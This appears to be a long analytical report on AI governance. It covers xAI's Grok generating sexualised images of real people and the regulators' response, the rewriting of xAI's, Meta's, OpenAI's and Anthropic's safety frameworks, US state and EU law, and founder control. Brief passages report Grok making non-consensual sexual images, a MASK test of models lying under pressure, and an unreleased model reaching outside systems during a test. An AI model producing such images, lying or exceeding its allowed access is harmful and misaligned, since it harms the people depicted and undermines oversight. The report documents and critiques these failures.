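The restriction of 9 January applied only on X, and people could still make pictures without paying in the separate Grok app, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026). In theory a paying customer is easier to trace. Henry Ajder, a deepfakes expert, told Nolan that he found this unconvincing because people can use false details and temporary payment methods, and that tracing someone helps only after the image exists. Ashley St. Clair, a commentator who has a child with Musk and whose pictures users had altered, said that many of the accounts targeting her already paid for verification. The British government called the change "insulting" to victims because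 it turned the making of unlawful images into a premium service.

Five days later X blocked the edits for paying users too, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026). But X said it would stop users from creating pictures of real people in bikinis or underwear only "in jurisdictions where such content is illegal", and that xAI would do the same in the Grok app. The Post found that users in the United States could still make such pictures in the app after the announcement.

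### What moved Musk's companies

Musk's companies restored the limits for reasons other than a loss of users. Average daily downloads of the Grok app were 72% higher from 1 to 19 January than in the same part of December, and Musk boasted about its app store ranking. The scandal was probably good for business by the measure he had championed at xAI.

Apple and Google do not seem to have forced the change either. By 9 January, three US senators, Ron Wyden, Edward Markey and Ben Ray Luján, had urged them to remove X and Grok from their app stores, but Grok climbed into the top ten free apps in Apple's store. Either company may have pressed Musk privately, but neither removed either app before the change.

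Government pressure is the most likely reason the limits were restored. The first limit came on the day of Ofcom's deadline, and the second came two days after Ofcom opened its formal investigation. Under British law, Ofcom can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). Several authorities acted in the same fortnight, so the dates don't show which mattered most.

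The terms of the second limit are better evidence of why it was imposed than its date is. Musk described Grok's principle as obeying "the laws of any given country or state", and the block on creating such pictures also depended on national law. A company worried mainly about the women in the pictures would have had little reason to vary the block by country. The United States has a federal law against sharing explicit images of people without their consent, but a picture of someone in a bikini might not count as explicit.

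At Twitter in 2022, Musk gave in to disappointed supporters sooner than to opponents. In January 2026 his companies gave in while he was still accusing Britain of wanting to suppress free speech, a claim reported in PoliticsHome's *Ofcom Launches Formal Investigation Into X Over Alleged Grok Sexualised Imagery*. A regulator he scorned could still influence him if it had the power to fine X or help get it blocked. Nobody outside the company knows whether he personally ordered either limit.

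The block came nine days after Ofcom first contacted X, which is fast for a large company, but by then the warnings from users were about seven months old. At the Centre's average rate, Grok would have made about 1.1 million sexualised images in the four days between Ofcom's first contact and the restriction to paying users.

### Whether the new limits worked

Nine Reuters journalists in the United States and Britain tested Grok after the January changes. They uploaded fully clothed photographs of themselves or colleagues and asked for sexual or degrading versions. In some requests they told Grok that the person had not consented, was vulnerable or would be humiliated. *Elon Musk's Grok Still Generates Nonconsensual Sexualized Images Despite X's Promised Curbs* (Gairola, 2026) reports that Grok complied in most cases in the first round and less often, but still at a significant rate, in a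 second round some days later.

The journalists made their requests in private, but X's promise about editing covered Grok's public account. X could therefore keep the promise as worded while users still got the same pictures privately. That would end most of the company's embarrassment but do less for the people in the photographs, since a user can save a private image and post it elsewhere.

A test by nine journalists cannot establish how often Grok complied with ordinary users, but ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama all refused the same prompts, so refusal was clearly possible. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told CNN that safeguards against such prompts use computing time, slow responses and sometimes block harmless requests. xAI may also have made its own task harder in 2025. If training had taught the model to make sexual images, any filter added later would have to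 catch all the ones it could still produce.

In June 2026, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* covered an investigation that had found explicit AI-made content still on Grok's platform. This means xAI had not removed the images five months after its promise, though it does not prove that Grok was still making them.

### What the investigations had decided by December 2026

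Ofcom welcomed the January block but kept open its case about the service X. In February and March it ran its own tests of Grok on X, using accounts and devices it controlled, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications announced a behavioural audit of X and Grok*. In a February update, Ofcom (2026) acknowledged that Britain's Online Safety Act has limitations regarding AI chatbots.

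On 14 October Ofcom began deciding whether X had broken the law. It had found that some users who had not verified their age could still see pornography on X. X then changed its systems to block this consistently, as The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) reports, and Ofcom narrowed the case to illegal content and the handling of complaints. Ofcom had now obtained a second change from X without issuing a fine. Its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) still listed the case as open.

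The European Commission opened its own investigation in early 2026 and had not announced a result by 3 December, when Vergnolle wrote about it. The EU's Digital Services Act requires X to assess and reduce the risks its service creates. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok, and that one classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". X wrote these reports itself and chose what to include, so the duty to assess risks in writing had little effect on Grok, which X left out.

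That same week, an EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect. Vergnolle questions whether Europe needed a new rule more than enforcement of the old one. The ban has one advantage over xAI's promises, since Musk cannot repeal it. Musk also states as a principle that Grok obeys local law, so the ban may influence the product even before anyone enforces it.

California's attorney general had sent a cease-and-desist order by early February. In March, the law firm Lieff Cabraser (2026) filed a class action for children shown in the images. The plaintiffs allege that xAI could have switched the feature off but instead restricted it to subscribers to profit from it.

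### What former staff said about safety

Half of xAI's 12 founders had left by 11 February 2026. Musk attributed some of the departures to a reorganisation meant to "improve speed of execution". Former employees gave The Verge a different explanation, summarised in The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns*. One said many colleagues had become disillusioned with Grok's focus on sexual content and its lack of safety standards. Another said there was "zero safety whatsoever in the company" and that Musk saw safety measures as censorship.

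"Zero" is an exaggeration, because xAI had a small safety team and advertised for more safety staff after the scandal. The censorship charge is more credible because CNN's source also described Musk's irritation with limits on Grok, though this isn't corroboration if the two newsrooms spoke to the same person.

Devin Kim, an engineer who joined xAI in 2024, gives a more favourable account of Musk. Kim sued xAI and SpaceX in a California court on 9 June 2026, three days before SpaceX's planned flotation, claiming that xAI had fired him for raising safety concerns. *xAI fired an engineer who raised alarms about Grok safety* (Bellan, 2026) reports that his complaint blames his supervisor, the co-founder Jimmy Ba. It alleges that Musk had directed xAI to follow the law and test its models properly, and that Ba ignored him. Kim also claims that in August 2025 Ba misrepresented a coding model to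 avoid testing required in the EU, and that Musk had to intervene. He says Ba fired him the next month, just before he was due to present his safety findings to xAI's leaders.

When Ba left xAI, *X-odus* (Nolan, 2026) reported that he had led the company's safety work as well as its research. If Kim is right, Ba was an obstacle to the safety work he led, and staff below him had nobody independent to turn to. Musk could overrule Ba, but only in disputes that reached him.

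Kim's account and the former employees' could both be true. He was concerned about weapons and discrimination, and he left about three months before the wave of sexual images. Musk may have wanted Grok tested for whether it would help people make bioweapons while disliking limits on nudity. Kim's complaint also gives only his side, and he now heads the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI.

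xAI and SpaceX did not immediately respond when reporters asked about the lawsuit. On 16 October Kim testified before New York City Council, which had subpoenaed SpaceX after the company missed an earlier hearing, according to CBS News' *Elon Musk's SpaceX testifies at NYC Council meeting on AI safety*. Gabriela Castillo Madrid, a senior manager in SpaceX's government relations team, was asked there about his dismissal. She answered, "I do not know about that incident," as Kang (2026), in *xAI Safety*, reports. Julie Menin, the council's speaker, told reporters afterwards that she did not believe her.

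## Written safety commitments and what makes them binding

In August 2025 xAI promised that employees could report breaches of its safety framework anonymously, with protection from retaliation. Devin Kim alleges that xAI fired him the next month for raising safety concerns. The version of the framework that took effect on 30 June 2026 no longer contains the promise.

xAI and Meta have both rewritten their frameworks. These documents deal with catastrophes such as biological attacks, major cyberattacks and AI that escapes human control, so they have little bearing on speech rules or Grok's politics. xAI updated its framework on 30 December 2025, during Grok's wave of sexualised images, and added nothing about them.

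### xAI's year as a benefit corporation

Musk set up xAI in 2023 as a Nevada benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must by law also pursue a public purpose. The Decoder reported that Nevada law required an outsider to assess xAI's social and environmental impact every year and xAI to publish a report on it.

xAI gave up this status in May 2024, while Musk was in a lawsuit with OpenAI, which he had helped to found. It did so quietly, and the news came out the following year, when CNBC reported on the state's records, according to MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*.

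The legal duty was probably a weak constraint. In general, only a benefit corporation's own shareholders or directors can sue it for neglecting its public purpose, and Musk controlled xAI. The annual report might have been more useful, since outsiders could have compared it with what the company did.

### Four versions of xAI's framework

xAI's *Risk Management Framework (Draft)* (2025), dated 10 February, included a plan to release an updated version within three months. That version appeared on 20 August, 102 days late.

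The draft applied only to models xAI had not yet begun to develop. Grok 4 came out in July 2025, but its training had started around September 2024, according to a disclosure attached to xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025). xAI therefore released its new flagship model without a safety framework that covered it.

The table compares the xAI draft with the two later versions from 2025 and with xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), which the company issued after SpaceX bought it.

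| Subject | February 2025 draft | August and December 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous knowledge | Suggested maximum scores on six tests | Grok answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted biology and chemistry questions | No figure |
| Honesty under pressure | Suggested limit: lies less than half the time | Dishonest less than half the time | No figure |
| Model exceeds a risk limit | Release possible if the benefits outweigh the risk | Same | Clause gone; xAI "will only proceed" if risks are acceptable |
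| A running system makes catastrophe more likely | xAI "would" shut it down | xAI "may" shut it down | xAI "may" shut it down |
| Staff reports of breaches | Anonymous and protected | Same | Clause gone |
| Changes to tests or limits | xAI will publish material changes | xAI intends to publish updates | No promise to publish |

The August 2025 version of xAI's *Risk Management Framework* changed "would" to "may", which left xAI free to keep a dangerous system running without breaking its commitment.

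A limit of 1 in 20 is weaker than it sounds because it applies to single questions. If every attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, someone who tried 20 wordings of a question would have a 64% chance of getting at least one answer. Real attempts are less independent, because a filter that catches one wording will often catch the next.

The honesty limit was much looser, since a model that lied 49% of the time would pass. It used MASK, a test that compares a model's answers to neutral questions with its answers under pressure to lie. AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* also argues that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment, in which a capable AI pursues harmful aims of its own.

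Some revisions tightened xAI's rules. In August the company focused on events that could cause more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. In December it adopted California's legal definition, which starts at 50 people killed or seriously injured. In June 2026 it added the risk of large-scale manipulation and dropped the clause that let benefits outweigh a bad test result.

However, the June version does not define an "acceptable" risk or list the "risk tiers" it mentions. In December, xAI had described its models as worse at hacking than a human professional. By June, it was warning that frontier models in general could already give meaningful help with cyberattacks, yet it set no public limit on that ability.

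None of the four versions specifies who may approve an exception or amend the text, and none requires advance notice or outside review of changes.

### How Meta replaced "stop" with "develop with mitigations"

Meta's *Frontier AI Framework (Version 1.1)* (2025) contained a firmer promise than any in xAI's documents. Meta wrote that "we will stop development" if a model reached the "critical" threshold and the company could not reduce the risk. Meta replaced this document with its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* on 7 April 2026, the day before it launched Muse Spark.

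| Subject | February 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Critical risk | "Stop development" | "Develop with Mitigations" |
| High risk | "Do not release" | "Deploy with mitigations" |
| Main test of risk | Would the model "uniquely enable" an attack? | Would it "substantially contribute" to one? |
| Who approves a release | "A leadership team" | The chief AI officer or the director of alignment and risk |
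| Who approves changes to the text | Nobody named | Both of those officers |
| Notice of changes | No promise | Publication with a justification; no advance notice |
| Open models | Meta intends to keep releasing them | No such intention |

The rules are much stricter than their new labels suggest. Both versions let Meta go ahead once it has reduced the risk to moderate, and the 2026 version still commits Meta to putting safeguards in place and testing them before it continues developing a critical-risk model. But Meta deleted the plain instruction to stop, which an employee could have quoted to a manager who wanted to continue while the team looked for a fix.

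The 2025 version also gave Meta a way to lower a model's rating from critical to high risk. If a model appeared to make an attack possible, Meta would pause and check whether an attacker still faced any other obstacle. If so, it would add that obstacle to the framework and test the model again.

Meta's new risk test is stricter. Under the old test, a model reached the critical threshold only if an attack would not happen without it. Under the new one, a model need only "substantially contribute" to an attack, a standard more models will meet. Meta also added loss of control to the risks it covers and promised a report on each major release "in a timely manner". That wording allowed it to release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 openly in October before it had published the full evaluation report.

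Meta's framework includes some figures, which the company presents as illustrations and may change. In one biology test, for example, a model must refuse or safely answer at least 80% of dangerous requests, and at least 40% when testers use common tricks to get around its refusals.

Meta's announcement, *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), called the new version of the framework "more rigorous" and did not mention the deleted promise to stop. Meta did record the change in a log at the end of the framework.

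Naming the people who decide makes it easier to hold someone responsible. But Alexandr Wang, the chief AI officer, also led the laboratory that built Muse Spark, and he supervises the director of alignment and risk. Their two signatures on an amendment are therefore a weak check. Zuckerberg has no formal part in either process, but both officers work for the company he runs.

### What the state laws punish

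California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, made these documents legally enforceable. Large developers must publish a framework and comply with it, and the state's attorney general can seek a civil penalty from a developer that breaks its own framework (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 53*, 2025). The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about compliance with the framework (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025).

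A company can still rewrite its safety commitments without anyone's approval. It must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days of a "material modification", according to DLA Piper (2025), but the law doesn't define that term.

The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. Meta's planned capital spending for 2026 averages more than that every five minutes. Repeated violations would cost more, and a public lawsuit could do damage beyond the penalty itself.

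SB 53 also extends whistleblower protections, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. These protections matter more now that xAI has dropped its own promise.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will require large developers to "implement, publish, and adhere to" their frameworks, according to Davis Polk (2026). A developer that breaks its framework will therefore also break New York law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports maximum penalties of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, down from $10 million and $30 million in the earlier version.

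Unlike California's law, New York's gives a financial regulator, the Department of Financial Services, broad power to make and enforce rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The department might use that power to make it harder for developers to rewrite their safety frameworks suddenly. As the law stands, a developer must follow its framework, but that duty doesn't stop it from changing what the framework says from one month to the next.

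Neither California nor New York requires outside audits. An earlier draft of California's SB 53 would have required annual audits, starting in 2030, to check whether developers followed their own safety protocols, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. New York lawmakers also removed an audit requirement before passing the final version of the RAISE Act (MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*).

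Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, will require large developers to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028. An auditor can find a breach that no employee has reported. But if the audit compares a company's conduct with its own framework, as California's draft proposed, the company can avoid a bad result by first removing any requirement it doesn't meet.

Laws that enforce a company's own promises also give it a reason to make vaguer ones. xAI removed its numerical limits six months after SB 53 took effect. The timing alone does not prove that the law caused the removal, and xAI was also adapting its framework to European rules.

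### What Europe requires

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, even if they rewrite their own frameworks. The European Commission enforces these duties and can fine companies that neglect them.

A voluntary code of practice explains how a company can comply. xAI took the four main risks in its June 2026 framework from the code. METR (2025), which tests AI models, has published an example framework that other developers can copy. It is based mainly on the code's safety chapter.

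The AI Act penalizes companies for managing risk poorly, whether or not they followed their own frameworks. A company could follow a weak framework exactly and still violate the Act. It could also replace a promised test with an equally good one and still comply. A founder who wants to weaken a framework would find the Act harder to escape than the state laws, but regulators and companies can argue for years over whether a risk assessment was good enough.

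### Limits that a founder could accept

A company's charter can set a date on which its founder's extra votes expire. If Meta had gone public in 2012 with a ten-year limit, Zuckerberg would have had roughly 13% of the votes when he rewrote the speech rules in January 2025. Shareholders can ask a court to enforce such a clause. But a founder with a majority and a friendly board could extend the date before it arrived, unless the charter left that decision to the other shareholders. An expiry date also only gives other shareholders the power to replace the board, without protecting any particular promise. Meta's outside investors mostly voted against more scrutiny of its AI in 2026.

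An independent committee could protect a promise directly if the company needed its consent to weaken the framework. The committee would need both a veto like the one Meta's directors had over the Class C shares and job security like that of the Oversight Board's members.

A founder gives up less by agreeing to advance notice. A company could promise to publish any loosening of its safety framework 60 days before the change took effect, which would give employees, customers and regulators time to object. Users could enforce the promise if it were in their contract, but if it appeared only in the framework, the founder could delete it along with the framework's other commitments.

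Anthropic, the developer of Claude, has no controlling founder. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a special class of shares that lets the trustees elect some of the directors, and eventually most of them. The trustees have no financial stake in the company. They can choose directors who would dismiss a chief executive for dropping an important policy, but they do not approve individual policies.

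Most changes to the trust need the trustees' agreement, but Anthropic said in 2023 that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change it without that agreement. The trust therefore protects the trustees better from one powerful shareholder than from a united group. The trust also did not prevent Anthropic from dropping its unilateral pause commitment in February 2026.

In June 2024, a group of current and former OpenAI employees wrote in a letter that AI companies had strong financial reasons to avoid oversight, and that "bespoke structures of corporate governance" would not change this. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee quoted the letter in its analysis of an earlier AI safety bill.

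### Deleting a test tomorrow

Suppose it is 2028 and Pellworth, the invented chatbot company whose founder holds 58% of the votes, is large enough for all these laws to apply. The company has promised in its framework that outside biologists will test every new model before release. A model is ready, but the test would take six weeks, and a rival has just released something better. The founder wants to delete the requirement tomorrow and release the model the day after. The table covers each device separately.

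| Device | Does it stop the deletion tomorrow? | What can happen afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | No | Pellworth must publish the new text and a reason within 30 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | No | The state can penalise Pellworth if it breaks the new text |
| Illinois's SB 315 | No | An auditor examines Pellworth at the next annual audit |
| EU AI Act | No | Pellworth must still assess biological risk and can face a fine |
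| Expiry date on extra votes | No | Once the date passes, other shareholders may be able to replace the board |
| Independent committee with a veto | Yes, if it refuses | The founder can try to replace its members |
| 60 days' notice | Delays it by 60 days | Staff, customers and regulators can object before the change |
| Trust that elects most directors | No | The directors can dismiss the founder as chief executive |

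Under the state laws, Pellworth breaks its framework and can face a penalty if it releases the model before deleting the requirement. It has a much better defence if it deletes the requirement first, though California's attorney general might argue that the old text still applied until Pellworth published the new one. Pellworth's lawyers would probably tell the founder to publish the new text the same morning. The public would then learn of the change at once, but the model would still come out untested the next day.

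The 60-day notice period would be longer than the six-week test, so the founder would gain nothing by trying to avoid the biologists. The founder could still get around the notice rule by deleting it one day and the test the next. Pellworth could prevent this by requiring 60 days' notice for changes to the notice rule too.

The committee's veto needs similar protection. Pellworth could write the committee into its charter, with a veto only over changes that loosen the framework. The founder could not then abolish the committee without the board's agreement. But with 58% of the votes, the founder could elect a board willing to propose the change, then vote it through. If directors are elected annually, that would take about a year at most. It could take much less if the charter let a majority shareholder replace directors in writing, without a meeting.

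## Whether founder-controlled developers reverse more than others

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all promised to pause if their models approached a danger threshold. By June 2026 all four had weakened or dropped the promise, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a report card on safety practices from an American non-profit. Of the four, only Meta has a founder who controls it alone. Google's parent company, Alphabet, has two founders who control it only if they vote together, and Anthropic and OpenAI have no controlling founder.

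xAI is not on the list, probably because its first draft framework already allowed it to exceed its own risk limits. A simple count of broken pause pledges would therefore rate xAI above Anthropic, although the index ranks Anthropic first and gives xAI an F. And because all four companies retreated, the count cannot show whether founder control makes a retreat more likely. The way each company went about it is more informative.

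### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023. In it, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, as the research organisation GovAI explains in its analysis *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic had always warned in the policy that it might revise its commitments if other developers did not follow similar ones.

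Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) removed the unilateral promise on 24 February 2026. The company will now delay a highly capable model if it has a clear lead over its competitors, or if every competitor with a comparable model can make a strong case that it has contained catastrophic risk. If Anthropic were level with four other companies and one of them were reckless, neither promise would apply.

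The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy, propose changes to it. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has no veto. Anthropic says these governance rules are similar to the earlier ones, so the board probably approved version 3.0 in the same way.

The discussion was long, and a staff member who led the rewrite had begun pushing for it in February 2025, a year before it took effect. That account comes from the side that won the argument, and it does not establish how freely opponents could object. Anthropic did not announce the policy to the public until the day it took effect.

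Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change:

- Tests often could not settle whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, which ruled out a strong argument that the risk was low but did not prove that it was high.
- Governments had moved slowly on AI safety and had come to favour competitiveness and growth.
- Some future safeguards might be impossible for one company to build alone. Anthropic cited a report by RAND, a research institute, that the security needed against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible".

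Anthropic also argued that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful would set the pace. In remarks to TIME that Semafor reported, one executive asked why Anthropic should "make unilateral commitments" while "competitors are blazing ahead".

The argument about pace is reasonable, but it applied just as well in 2023. A unilateral promise matters mainly when rivals carry on, so making it depend on rivals removes it when keeping it would be hardest. Anthropic also acknowledges in the new policy that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen". It withdrew the promise before anything had tested it, rather than breaking it by pushing ahead with a model it thought too dangerous. Even so, the blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely thought it had broken its commitments.

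A better argument for the change is that risk assessments could be more honest without a requirement to stop work. If a dangerous test result obliges a company to stop, everyone there has a reason to conclude that the result is not dangerous. The staff member who led the rewrite had felt that pressure but had not seen it lead to an unreasonable decision.

The revision tightened other rules. Anthropic must now publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months and, about once a year, commission an outside check of whether it has followed its procedures. In some circumstances it must also get an outside review of its risk reports, though its models at the time did not yet require one. The old promise had lasted 29 months. Anthropic had issued three more versions of the policy by 26 May 2026, and that July the index still recommended that it restore the pause.

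### OpenAI's limit on risky releases

In December 2023, OpenAI promised not to release any model that posed more than a "medium" risk. It replaced that rule on 15 April 2025. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) drops the "low" and "medium" levels and lets the company release a model with High capability, such as one that could help a novice make a known biological weapon, once safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk.

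The new framework also lets OpenAI lower its own requirements if another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI must confirm what the rival has done, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk, announce the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. Fortune (2025) described the clause more broadly, as a willingness to consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one.

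That last condition may require little. Suppose OpenAI blocks 99% of dangerous requests and a rival releases a similar model that blocks 60%. OpenAI could drop to 61% and still be more protective than the rival. The condition on overall risk might rule out a cut that large, but OpenAI itself decides whether that condition is met.

OpenAI also moved persuasion out of the framework, so it now relies on its usage policies and misuse investigations to address attempts to sway voters. Other parts became stricter or more detailed, including new reports on whether each safeguard works. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the announcement published the same day, credits the company's own testing and outside experts but gives no dates for the discussions.

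Under OpenAI's framework, the chief executive, or someone the chief executive appoints, makes the final decision on changes. A Safety Advisory Group reviews them first, but the same leaders appoint its members for one-year terms and can decide without it. The framework states that the group cannot "filibuster". The board can reverse a decision afterwards.

A company without a controlling founder can still let one person change a safety promise. Under the companies' written rules, about as few people can block a change to OpenAI's safety framework as to Meta's content rules. But Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, cannot use his own votes to replace directors who overrule him, as Mark Zuckerberg can at Meta.

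### Alphabet's two founders

Larry Page and Sergey Brin founded Google, but neither runs it. Sundar Pichai is chief executive of both Google and Alphabet, and an independent director, John Hennessy, chairs the board. Page and Brin are two of its ten members.

Alphabet's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement* (2026) reports that Larry Page holds 27.4% of the votes and Sergey Brin 25.3%. Their combined 52.7% is enough to elect the whole board. They own less than 11% of the company, according to PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*, a shareholder proposal to phase out the extra votes that some shares carry. Alphabet also pays its staff in non-voting Class C shares, so these grants do not dilute the founders' voting power. Meta's disputed plan would protect Zuckerberg's voting power in a similar way.

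Neither Page nor Brin controls Alphabet alone. If they disagreed and every share were voted, Page would need about 48% of the remaining votes to win and Brin about 52%, so outside shareholders would decide the outcome. Each founder is therefore a possible check on the other, and Meta and SpaceX have no such check.

Google had banned military uses of its AI, but the Future of Life Institute found that the company gradually reversed course between 2024 and 2026, as did Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. xAI and the French developer Mistral were already looking for defence work. The institute's index does not identify who at Google made the decision or how long they discussed it, but the institute criticises Google DeepMind for not making clear which internal body, if any, could halt a release without senior executives' agreement.

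Google should resemble Meta if a founder's votes are enough to make a company's promises fragile, but it should look more like OpenAI if the founder must also be running the company. The index's grades don't settle the question, because Google's fall midway between the other two companies' grades. Future of Life Institute reviewers gave Google a C for its safety framework, compared with C+ for OpenAI and C- for Meta, and a C- for governance and accountability, compared with C for OpenAI and D+ for Meta. The retreat from military bans doesn't settle it either, because it happened under all three kinds of control.

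### The reversals compared

The last column of this table shows how long each company held its position before abandoning it, the closest available measure of how durable its promises were.

| Reversal | Who controls the company | Public notice | Known deliberation | Direction | Life of the old position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter: council before restoring accounts, 2022 | Musk | A one-day poll | None | Looser | 22 days |
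| Twitter: account tracking Musk's plane, 2022 | Musk | None | None | Tighter | 38 days |
| Twitter: ban on links to rivals, 2022 | Musk | None | None | Looser | Under a day |
| Meta: speech rules, 2025 | Zuckerberg | None | Six weeks, up to a dozen people | Looser | About 8 years (fact-checking) |
| xAI: publishing every prompt change, 2025 | Musk | None | Unknown | Looser | Under 8 weeks |
| Meta: no parental controls on chatbots, 2025 | Zuckerberg | Months | Unknown | Tighter | 19 months |
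| xAI: loose limits on sexual images, 2026 | Musk | None | Unknown | Tighter | About 6 months |
| Meta: open flagship models, 2026 | Zuckerberg | A hint 8 months before | Unknown | Tighter | 21 months |
| Meta: promise to stop development, 2026 | Zuckerberg | None known | Unknown | Mixed | 14 months |
| xAI: numerical risk limits, 2026 | Musk | None known | Unknown | Mixed | 10 months |
| OpenAI: "medium" risk limit, 2025 | No controlling founder | None | Unknown | Mixed | 16 months |
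| Anthropic: unilateral pause, 2026 | No controlling founder | None | About a year | Looser on pausing, tighter on reporting | 29 months |
| Google: ban on military uses, by 2026 | Two founders jointly | Unknown | Unknown | Looser | Unknown |

Musk's companies account for all the positions that lasted less than a year. Most of those were single posts or product settings, though, and Anthropic and OpenAI have surely changed hundreds of product settings that no newspaper covered.

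The four safety frameworks are a fairer comparison. Anthropic's promise lasted 29 months, OpenAI's 16, Meta's 14 and xAI's 10. Meta and xAI, the two founder-controlled companies, had the shortest-lived promises, but this would happen by chance one time in six if control made no difference.

The dates of the promises could also explain the order. Anthropic published its framework first, in September 2023, followed by OpenAI that December, Meta in February 2025 and xAI with its finished version in August 2025. A promise made in February 2025 and dropped by the end of 2026 cannot have lasted 29 months. The earlier a company made its promise, the longer the promise lasted, and a surge of competitive pressure in 2025 and 2026 would have produced this pattern under any form of control.

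The companies differ most in how long they deliberated, from about a year at Anthropic to apparently not at all before some of Musk's decisions at Twitter. But a social network's rules are not comparable to a catastrophic-risk policy. A fair comparison would use the time Meta and xAI spent rewriting their own risk frameworks, which is unknown.

### What the safety rankings measure

The Future of Life Institute's index grades nine developers on 37 indicators in six areas, including risk testing, current harms, governance and information sharing, but it does not count reversals. For the July 2026 edition, staff gathered public documents and survey answers up to 3 June. Seven outside experts then graded each company in each area against fixed standards, deciding for themselves how to weight the indicators, and the institute averaged their grades.

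eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that Anthropic scored highest, with 2.66 on a scale where a B is worth 3, followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01. Meta was fourth, followed by Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud (both Chinese), xAI, DeepSeek (also Chinese) and Mistral.

A ranking like this can be weaker evidence against founder control than it looks. Suppose an index covered seven companies, and the two with controlling founders came last. There are 21 ways to place two companies among seven positions, and only one puts both at the bottom, so this would happen by chance 4.8% of the time. Now suppose Alphabet, whose classification is debatable, also counts as controlled but ranks higher. There are 35 ways to place three companies, and five of them fill both bottom positions, so the probability triples to 14.3%.

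Meta and xAI actually placed fourth and seventh, a much less striking result. Their positions add up to 11. Of the 36 possible pairs of positions among nine companies, 16 add up to 11 or more, so two companies placed at random would do at least this badly 44% of the time. The table repeats the calculation for other groupings and for the previous edition, from December 2025, which covered eight companies.

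| Companies compared | Positions of those counted as founder-controlled | Chance of a result at least this bad |
|---|---|---|
| All nine | Meta 4, xAI 7 | 16 in 36 (44%) |
| All nine, counting Alphabet | Google 3, Meta 4, xAI 7 | 54 in 84 (64%) |
| The five American companies | Meta 4, xAI 5 | 1 in 10 (10%) |
| The five American companies, counting Alphabet | Google 3, Meta 4, xAI 5 | 1 in 10 (10%) |
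| Eight companies, December 2025 | xAI 4, Meta 6 | 12 in 28 (43%) |

The American companies are the most alike, and among them the founder-controlled ones come last. But five companies are too few to draw a conclusion from, because even the most lopsided result possible would happen by chance one time in ten.

These figures assume that the Chinese developers and Mistral have no controlling founder, which would need checking for each company. If DeepSeek, in eighth place, did have one, the 44% would fall to 19%. If Mistral did too, it would fall to 3%, low enough for many researchers to call the link statistically significant.

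Rankings also changed at companies where the same founder stayed in charge. Between December and July, Meta rose from sixth to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. In December, *It’s ‘kind of jarring’* (Kulp, 2025) had listed Meta, xAI and DeepSeek among the companies with some of the worst grades for existential safety, which covers their plans for handling AI that could threaten humanity. By July, Meta and xAI both had an F in that area, but so did every other company outside the top three.

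Governance is one of the six areas, so reviewers who distrust founder control can mark a company down for having it. Part of any link between founder control and a low score would then come from the scoring itself.

### Promises that were expensive to keep

Kept promises are evidence as well as broken ones. A promise that a company keeps despite real sacrifice is a better sign of durability than one that has not yet been tested.

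OpenAI provides the best example from a company without a controlling founder. On 7 August 2026, it announced that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity (OpenAI, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). Its framework requires it to "halt further development" at that level until it has specified adequate safeguards. Eleven days later, it announced that it had paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, after an unreleased model reached outside systems during a test (eWeek, *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, 2026).

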